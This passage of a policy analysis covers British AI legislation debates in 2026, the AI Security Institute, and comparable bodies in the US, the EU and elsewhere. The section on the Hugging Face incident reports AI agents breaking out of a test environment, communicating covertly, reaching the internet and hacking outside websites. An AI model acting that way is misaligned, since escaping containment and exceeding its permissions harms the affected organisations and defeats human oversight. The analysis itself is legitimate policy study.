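Governments often respond to security threats with legislation, and the British government was already doing so for computer networks. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would toughen the rules for essential services, such as health, energy and water, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a speaker asked why ministers were legislating on cyber-security but hesitating over AI safety. The speaker thought Britain feared holding back growth, and argued that regulation was "not antithetical to growth".

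Others argued for binding rules on security grounds alone. In January, the Liberal Democrat peer Clement-Jones told the Lords about a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic had detected the previous September (*AI Systems*, 2026). It was the first documented large-scale cyber-espionage campaign to use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Clement-Jones supported "red lines", or limits that AI developers must not cross.

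The growth framing was just as useful to supporters of a law. When the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked about the missing bill in May, she called AI Britain's "most important economic opportunity in a generation" and asked for a strategy built on trust and standards. Another MP said very high standards were one of the best ways to make AI contribute to growth. Both MPs used Kyle's argument that growth depends on safety and asked ministers to take it further than he had.

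The framings therefore did not stop anyone from arguing for binding rules, and they probably gave MPs language that ministers found hard to reject. But by the summer of 2026, MPs had secured neither a bill nor the promised consultation.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote in a letter to Narayan that the agents had communicated through an unapproved message board and hacked Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Digital Journal's *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead* (2026) adds that they first broke out of a confined environment and connected to the internet.

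Onwurah asked whether the rules for reporting such incidents were adequate and whether ministers were considering new statutory requirements. A Reuters report published on 4 September, the day of the letter, gave her question about reporting more weight. According to the report, as relayed by Irwin (2026) in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German website in May, and company officials had known about it for weeks without telling the public.

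Narayan (2026) responded to the summer's incidents three days later in a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update*. He said all of them had happened in testing or development environments, some with safeguards deliberately reduced. One was the institute's own. He thought existing security practices and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" the incidents.

This could reassure people, because it means that known techniques would have been enough to contain the companies' agents. But it is also a standard argument for regulation. If well-resourced developers know which precautions would work and still don't take them, the government has a reason to require those precautions. The institute's incident complicates the point only slightly, since a law could also apply to government laboratories.

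In the same statement, Narayan said that the organisations affected had all met their own countries' cyber-security standards. This suggests that tougher rules for potential victims will not be enough, because a well-defended organisation can still suffer when a developer loses control of its agents. Yet most of his proposals were defensive. They included £115 million for biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving agents, and possibly strengthening cyber-security guidance and a forthcoming statutory code of practice. He did not propose a law on developing frontier AI.

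The incident still changed the debate. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He was considering changes to the cyber bill to cover AI systems escaping control, including how organisations might report near misses. The same day, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary". He also told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, although he had no power to stop them.

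### Ten gaps in the law

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set out what such powers might cover in *Guardrails for growth*, its report of 18 November 2026. It identified ten gaps:

- The government has no statutory right of access to models, no system for independently verifying companies' safety claims and no mandatory reporting of incidents. Whistleblowers have too little protection.
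- Controls on how companies train, contain and internally use their models are insufficient. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release, and the government has no power to restrict or halt a release. Safeguards are also too weak for releases that nobody can reverse.
- The government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, and the rules on liability and compensation are inadequate.

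A release is irreversible when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then copy the model and run it on their own computers, so the developer cannot withdraw it after discovering a danger, and a power to act after release would come too late.

The committee proposed five approaches that would work together: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and international cooperation. The statutory duty would make developers responsible for dangers that Parliament had not listed. That is useful for a technology that changes faster than statutes, but companies might reasonably complain that they could not tell in advance what the law required.

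The committee used both of the government's framings, security and growth, in its case for these measures. It cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about hostile groups' interest in using AI for attacks and biological weapons. On growth, it used the same OECD estimates as the Treasury and calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It said people would not use AI widely enough to achieve such gains unless they trusted it.

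The £400 billion figure uses the top of the OECD's range, and the same method gives roughly £120 billion at the bottom. Both are estimates of what AI might add, not of what regulation would add by increasing trust. Still, the committee showed that the growth framing can easily support binding rules, and ministers would find it awkward to reject that reasoning after using it to justify the institute's budget.

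The committee's proposals would be harder to enforce than to justify. The committee acknowledged that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could require companies to give the institute access to any model they sell in Britain, but a company could then decide not to sell there. Halting a release might protect the public from a dangerous model or deprive British hospitals of a useful one, so the committee was right to ask ministers to define acceptable risk.

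### The committee's difficulty in meeting the institute

Parliament needs to be able to question the institute if ministers use its work as a reason not to legislate. After waiting almost two months for a reply to his committee's July request for a meeting, Byrne told the institute's director on 7 September that the meeting was central to the evidence the committee needed. He complained that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" and asked for a new date by 15 September.

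The delay is better evidence of weak accountability than of the confidentiality that critics associate with security work. Byrne did not say that the institute had given secrecy as a reason, and it had other problems that summer, including a move to a new department and an investigation into its own agents. If Parliament had founded the institute by statute, it could have required regular reports, and MPs would have depended less on when the director was available.

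The institute had reason to be careful, because its findings were among the best evidence for legislation but it needed the cooperation of the companies that a law would restrict. In October, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as "treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder". The institute had said that month that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

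Onwurah was worried about a similar closeness to the industry. In her September letter she criticised Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, for taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of the research funder ARIA, which she called a clear conflict of interest. Clifford had earlier advised that any regulation should preserve the companies' trust in the institute. His later job makes it harder for ministers to present that advice as disinterested, though it doesn't show that he was trying to please the companies when he gave it.

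### Washington, copyright and other causes of delay

Relations with Washington could explain the delay even if the framing had no effect. Labour promised its law while Joe Biden was president, and the plan faded after Donald Trump returned to office. Most of the companies it would have covered are American, so Britain would have imposed duties on them that the US Congress had not. That difference was still a problem in September 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump signed an accord on model safety with AI executives, one of several voluntary measures that month, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills.

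Clark, Lloyd and Narayan did not give American pressure as a reason in the answers quoted above, but they would have had diplomatic motives for leaving it out. Narayan did concede in July that having none of these companies in Britain "does limit the policy space". If Kyle renamed the institute partly to please Washington, as the timing of the Munich speech suggests, the new language and the delay in legislating may have had the same cause. In that case, the framing itself would have caused little of the delay.

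Copyright is a less convincing explanation. Breese reports that Narayan claimed Britain had effectively banned superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). Narayan's reasons were that Britain lacked the infrastructure and that its copyright law made developing a frontier language model "currently illegal". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating this. A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed. If it copies other people's work without permission, it will generally face a civil claim from the owners but is unlikely to have committed a crime.

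Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, it had to abandon its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. British customers can therefore use a frontier model that might have been hard to train lawfully in Britain. The dispute between AI companies and copyright owners could make a broad AI bill more contentious, but it would not prevent ministers from passing a short one about testing and reporting. None of the 2025 answers mention the dispute.

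The timing suggests that ministers stopped promising a law more because of growth and relations with Washington than because of the security framing. Clark still promised a law after Kyle had renamed the institute, and stopped when ministers were emphasising economic opportunity and adjusting to Trump. The security framing became more important later, when Narayan argued that voluntary testing was already working, but by then ministers had not mentioned the bill in their answers for a year.

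### Powers through the cyber bill

Ministers have come closest to binding rules for frontier developers in a security bill. Smith reported on 24 October that the government had added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill allowing it to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and impose sanctions if they refused. The bill could cover a developer if an energy company or data centre depended on its model.

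Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives a more modest description of an amendment the government introduced on 19 October, apparently the same one or part of the same package. The amendment would help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. After consulting industry, ministers would fill in the details through secondary legislation, which receives less scrutiny than a bill. How much the clause would require of developers depends heavily on those details.

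If Smith is right about its scope, the clause is good evidence against the claim that security language weakens the case for law. Ministers had avoided a bill on frontier AI for more than a year, then sought power over its developers as soon as they could treat the problem as cyber-security. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes a description from that month of frontier AI as a question of national security and "also a question of democratic power". Yet Parliament had little chance to exercise that power, because the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments. Smith, who opposed the clause, expected only one real opportunity for debate.

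Securitisation theory predicts this combination of stronger powers and hurried scrutiny. The clause would also leave out much of what Labour had promised. A developer might face an inspection if its model endangered the electricity supply, but probably not if the model treated job applicants unfairly. The security framing may therefore have made binding rules more likely while narrowing the range of harms they would cover.

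### Burnham's four principles

On 30 November 2026 Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees, and called for a "line in the sand" on AI. He had just received the institute directors' letter about AI advancing faster than people's ability to control it. He also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. One recent attack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and he suspected the attackers had used AI.

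The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives the four principles he wanted other countries to adopt:

- People must be able to make AI do what they want, notice when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI must be a force for good, with developers building it for purposes such as science and medicine and keeping it from bad actors.

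Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed his committee's report. They do partly overlap with it, particularly on independent checks and incident reporting. But Burnham did not say who would have the legal power to intervene, what would happen to a company that refused an inspection, or who would compensate people harmed by AI. His wish to keep powerful models from bad actors also seems to conflict with the open release of model weights, and he did not say whether he would restrict such releases.

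Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles at its summit in November 2027. The institute will publish proposed international standards before then, and Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. An international agreement could make a British law more effective, because companies would find it harder to avoid common rules by favouring one country over another. But it would not usually bind developers until governments wrote it into their own laws.

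The business committee had proposed international cooperation alongside domestic legislation. Burnham put international cooperation first when MPs asked him about an AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He acknowledged that the cyber bill did not fully address the problems of AI and that governments might need to introduce safeguards before the summit. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wanted a dedicated AI law, but his government had already emphasised the role of existing regulators in its reply to the committee on 20 November.

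At the end of November the cyber bill was still before Parliament, and the government planned to amend it again to commit ministers to reviewing whether the new rules should cover public services. As of 2 December, ministers had neither introduced the frontier AI law that Labour promised in 2024 nor set a date for doing so.

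## How other bodies fared under similar pressure

The British record alone cannot show how the institute would have fared if Kyle had kept its old name and full range of subjects. The closest comparisons are other public bodies that faced the same minister, or the same American administration, and presented their work differently.

### What a few cases can show

This section looks for bodies that resemble the institute in most respects but frame their work differently. An ideal match would be another testing body with similar staff, money and voluntary access to models, under a similar growth-first government, that kept presenting its work as safety. The framing would be a likely reason if that body lost its funding while the institute kept its own, but it probably made little difference if the two did equally well.

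No other country has a body that closely matches Britain's AI Security Institute. The closest bodies differ in size, legal form and purpose, and any of those differences could explain why one did better than another.

A handful of cases can therefore weaken a claim more easily than prove one. For example, the claim that a testing body needs a security label to win companies' cooperation would be false if even one body under similar pressure had won it without the label. But the claim would remain unproven even if ten bodies had both the label and the cooperation, because the companies might have cooperated with all ten for their technical skill.

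The cases are also not fully independent. The US government renamed its institute less than four months after Kyle renamed Britain's, so one decision may have influenced the other, or both governments may have been responding to the same political change. Neither the American body nor the Alan Turing Institute closed, so the comparison has to rest on money, access and the range of research. The data ethics unit did disappear, soon after ministers had given it a new name that emphasised the adoption of technology.

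### America's safety institute becomes a centre for innovation

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new version "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

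Kyle had offered security as a reason to trust the institute, while Lutnick treated some past uses of the word as a pretext. Yet the tasks the department gave the centre were largely about security. Its staff would make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks", such as helping with cyber-attacks or with biological or chemical weapons. They would also check foreign systems for hidden malicious behaviour and help industry write voluntary standards. The department did not list loss of control, which Kyle had kept.

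The centre must also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The British institute's closest partner abroad therefore has instructions to resist the kind of law that Labour had promised.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group ARI in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name with bipartisan support. Carvao (2025) thought the renaming marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition.

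The centre's later work partly supports each of them. The staff went on testing models for dangerous abilities, as MacKenzie expected. But the first three of the five areas of focus that NIST (2026) listed for the centre that March were spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad and tracking competition with China. Only the last two, secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries, were mainly about security.

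### Little money and a larger role

The new framing did not quickly bring the American body more money. It had $10 million and around a dozen staff, according to Araujo and colleagues' October 2024 survey of the first institutes. For the 2026 financial year, the first after the renaming, Congress again allocated it $10 million, out of $55 million for NIST's work on AI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an appeal to the members of Congress who control spending.

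IFP, an American think tank, puts the centre's working budget for that year at about $15 million. That includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund. The loan was made before the renaming, so it can't have been a reward for the new name.

The following year brought better signs of political favour. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a congressional hearing in January 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The administration then requested $27 million for the 2027 financial year, well over twice the existing appropriation. It disliked talk of "AI safety" but still asked for a much larger testing body, which suggests that the new framing had at least removed an obstacle.

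The money had apparently not arrived by November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, still gave the centre's funding as $10 million a year. That was about an eighth of the British institute's budget. IFP, which was campaigning for a bigger centre, estimates that doing all the work the administration has assigned to the centre would cost $84 million a year. Its estimate for a minimal version was $26 million.

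The centre had a dozen staff in 2024. ABC News later described it as tiny and reported departures, but gave no staff total. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

Although short of money, the centre gained a larger role in testing models before release. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST said earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's instructions. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. This access is similar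 to the British institute's, although the centre's budget is a fraction of the size.

In June Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary testing system for the most advanced models. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order created a basis for workable regulation but should have made testing mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, was more worried that it relied on the president's discretion, bypassing ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The government used that discretion forcefully the same month when it restricted Anthropic's newest models through export controls, citing national security, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*.

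Officials finished designing the tests, which measure how well models can hack, by 3 August. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, noted that this came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The government was still keeping the framework secret in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, despite an earlier agreement with a non-profit organisation that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

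This secrecy matters to Britain because, as Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, nobody outside can tell whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In September, the same White House office had asked companies to let American agencies test new models before the British did.

Secrecy also affected the centre's own publications. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. By August, members of Congress were asking why the capability reports had stopped. NIST has since announced the centre's guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and opened a draft guide for public comment until February 2027, so ABC News was too broad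 in saying that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

The centre also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released six days after Hsiao's article, so its silence seems to apply mainly to American models. Britain's institute, by contrast, was still publishing unflattering findings about OpenAI and Anthropic models that summer and autumn, which shows that bodies with a security label can differ widely in how open they are.

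### The label or the danger

The administration has since renamed the centre again, which offers a rough test of how much its name matters. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". In this case, the stated work did not change with the name, and neither, so far, has the reported budget. But Trump was changing the vocabulary of the whole government, so the centre gained no advantage over other bodies by adopting the new term.

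The 2025 renaming mattered more, because it came with instructions and a new account of the centre's purpose. The change probably helped the centre stay open under officials who disliked the old account. The request for $27 million supports this, since IFP says the administration prepared it before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a jump in AI's ability to carry out large cyber-attacks.

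Rising capability better explains the events of 2026. IFP describes how the White House hurriedly formed a task force after those two models appeared, while the Treasury and the central bank called in the heads of banks. Officials then finished the hacking tests soon after AI tools had broken into real companies. By then they would have needed somebody to test models, under any name.

That does not mean they had to use the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could mute findings that embarrass the industry, while others think closeness to the president might bring the centre prominence and money. The British institute moved closer to the head of government in the same year and received a large funding increase three months later, but the American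 centre has not yet received one.

A law might give the American centre a firmer position. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) included a section on the centre under the heading of frontier AI governance. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The centre therefore had support in Congress and industry that didn't obviously depend on the language of either renaming.

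### A security focus imposed on the Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a useful comparison because it dealt with the same minister as the AI Security Institute in the same year. It is an independent research organisation that relies heavily on public funding, and it has studied health and the environment as well as defence. David Cameron's government set it up in 2015, and in 2024 the Conservatives gave it £100 million over five years.

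In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the Turing's chair, Doug Gurr, asking the institute to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" first. He also wanted new leaders with a suitable background. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reported that further government investment would depend on the institute delivering this vision.

*Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025) reports that Kyle's letter also promised to hold research funding from defence and national security at its current level for three years, and to place more security staff at the Turing. Kyle said the Turing should receive the funding it needed for its reforms, but warned that ministers might review its longer-term funding as early as 2026.

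The Turing did not resist in public. Its spokesperson welcomed the recognition of its "critical role" and said it was already working on defence and national security. It hired Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commodore, to advise on how it could support the government's ambitions. It also began a programme to protect energy, transport and other essential services from cyber-attack.

By the autumn the Turing had closed, completed or transferred to other organisations 78 research projects that did not fit its new direction. Its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, had said in April, three months before Kyle's letter, that it would take forward only 22 of its 104 projects. The dates therefore don't support attributing the transformation to the letter alone, as Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* does.

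Kyle's letter came after the decision and so cannot have caused it, but the letter may have affected which projects survived. The existing strategy had covered health, the environment and defence, and Kyle asked the Turing to narrow it further. He may also have applied pressure before he wrote. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) reports that employees alleged he had threatened to withdraw funding unless the Turing focused on defence, but does not date the threat.

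The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her departure on 4 September, two months after Kyle had asked for new leadership. She said the transformation was ending and it was the right time for somebody else. At the end of 2024, 93 staff had already signed a letter expressing no confidence in the leadership, and a review by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, had called for changes to how the Turing was run. Kyle's intervention probably made it harder for Innes to stay, but she might have left without it.

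UKRI, which funds the Turing, endorsed Kyle's direction in its next review, in 2026. In *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, UKRI praised the Turing's science but concluded that the institute's value for money and strategic alignment were "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, and more outside scientific scrutiny. UKRI asked for a plan by September 2026, which independent assessors would examine.

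The Turing had still not fully narrowed its work that October. Job advertisements in The Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results* listed the environment, sustainability and fundamental research alongside defence. One was for a senior scientist to work on "sovereign" language models, at a salary of up to £115,000. The institute seems to have kept some of its older subjects while adding the kind of work ministers wanted.

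The Turing case supports the survival reading better than the American one in one respect, because Kyle was willing to make the Turing's funding depend on a security focus five months after he renamed the AI Security Institute. He might have put similar pressure on the AI Security Institute if it had insisted on a broader social remit. But ministers had more reasons to press the Turing. Its staff were unhappy and its funder had doubts about its management, while the AI Security Institute had a good reputation with AI companies and was already testing for weapons and cyber-attack risks.

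The losses are also easier to see at the Turing. It gave up projects that were under way, although some of the 78 had finished and others continued elsewhere, whereas the AI Security Institute had published almost nothing on bias when Kyle excluded the subject from its work. Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, told Times Higher Education that the Turing's narrower focus could exclude many academics, and doubted that it would still count as a national institute for the whole field.

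This makes Kyle's assurance that others would deal with bias less convincing. The Turing had recently done more work on responsible AI and ethics, and it ran one of the four projects in the Fairness Innovation Challenge. If its researchers can do less of this work, fewer places will study some of the subjects the AI Security Institute has dropped.

### Bodies with a safety name or a law behind them

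The EU's AI Office, founded in early 2024, has the strongest legal position of these bodies. It regulates AI across the European Union under a dedicated law, and Araujo and colleagues report that it received €46.5 million to set up. It also has an AI safety unit and treats testing general-purpose models as a core activity. Its founders did not need to present it as a security body, because the law assigned it work that had to be done.

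The Office is only a partial counterexample to the survival reading, because it answers to European institutions rather than a British minister and so never faced the same budget decisions. But it shows that governments can protect testing capacity by giving it legal duties, which fits the evidence from British public bodies that regulators are less likely to close.

Canada and Japan are closer to the British model. By April 2024, Canada had promised C$50 million for a safety institute. Japan's government had set up its AI Safety Institute that February, under its council for science and technology, to test models and develop standards. The institute's budget was unclear.

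In 2024, governments were evidently willing to fund bodies with "safety" in their names. But they made those decisions before Trump returned to office, so the decisions are not evidence of how well the name would protect a body afterwards. Neither country's institute depended on Kyle for money, and neither had Britain's wide access to American models, so Washington had less to withhold from them.

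Access is the best point of comparison. Narayan said in August 2026 that only Britain and the United States saw almost every leading Western model before release. If he was right, the two governments with the best access were the two that had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names.

That pattern is weak evidence for the new framing, because both institutes had tested unreleased models in 2024 under their old names. Britain also had the advantage of starting first and spending heavily, while the American institute belonged to the government with authority over most of the companies. The EU's long wait to test Mythos 5 suggests that legal power does not guarantee quick access.

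In 2024, the survey by Araujo and colleagues described testing whether AI could help with cyber-attacks and with chemical and biological weapons as central to the British, American and Japanese institutes, all of which had "safety" in their names. Governments therefore did not need new names to put security risks at the centre of testing, although the new framing may have made it easier to leave other subjects out.

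Governments had begun to move away from the word "safety" before Trump's election. By July 2024 France had turned the next AI Safety Summit into an "AI Action Summit", and it called its own testing body an evaluation centre. Araujo and colleagues thought a second wave of institutes might give more attention to innovation and the benefits of AI, partly because this would appeal to developing countries. Washington's hostility probably sped up a change that other governments wanted for their own reasons.

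The international network of these bodies also changed its name, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security". Members whose governments disagree about both words can still compare how they test models, and the network has published a list of good practices and open questions for this testing. Dropping "safety" may have made cooperation with Washington easier, but a neutral scientific name could do that without narrowing the subject to security.

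The table compares the cases. Its entries for the EU, Canada and Japan describe their position in October 2024, except those on access, which follow Narayan's account of August 2026.

| Body | Framing | Funding | Access before release | Legal power over developers | Outcome | Explanation favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, Britain | Security and growth | £60 million a year planned; £120 million more announced in 2026 | Wide, with interruptions in 2026 | None | Open and closer to the prime minister | The case to be explained |
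| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, United States (now CAISSI) | Innovation, standards and security | $10 million a year before and after the 2025 renaming | Wide, by voluntary agreement | None | Open, but small and without a permanent head | Framing for staying open in 2025; rising capability for its role in 2026 |
| Alan Turing Institute, Britain | Defence and security, at a minister's insistence | £100 million over five years, with a possible review | Not applicable | None | Open, with 78 fewer projects | Ministerial pressure, added to earlier management problems |
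| AI Office, EU | Safety within a broad law | €46.5 million to set up | Less than Britain's | Regulates the EU market | Established as a regulator | Legal duties as an alternative to reframing |
| Safety institute, Canada | Safety | C$50 million promised | Less than Britain's | None reported | Being set up | None clearly, because it faced different pressure |
| AI Safety Institute, Japan | Safety | Unclear | Less than Britain's | None | Operating | Weakly against the need for a security label |
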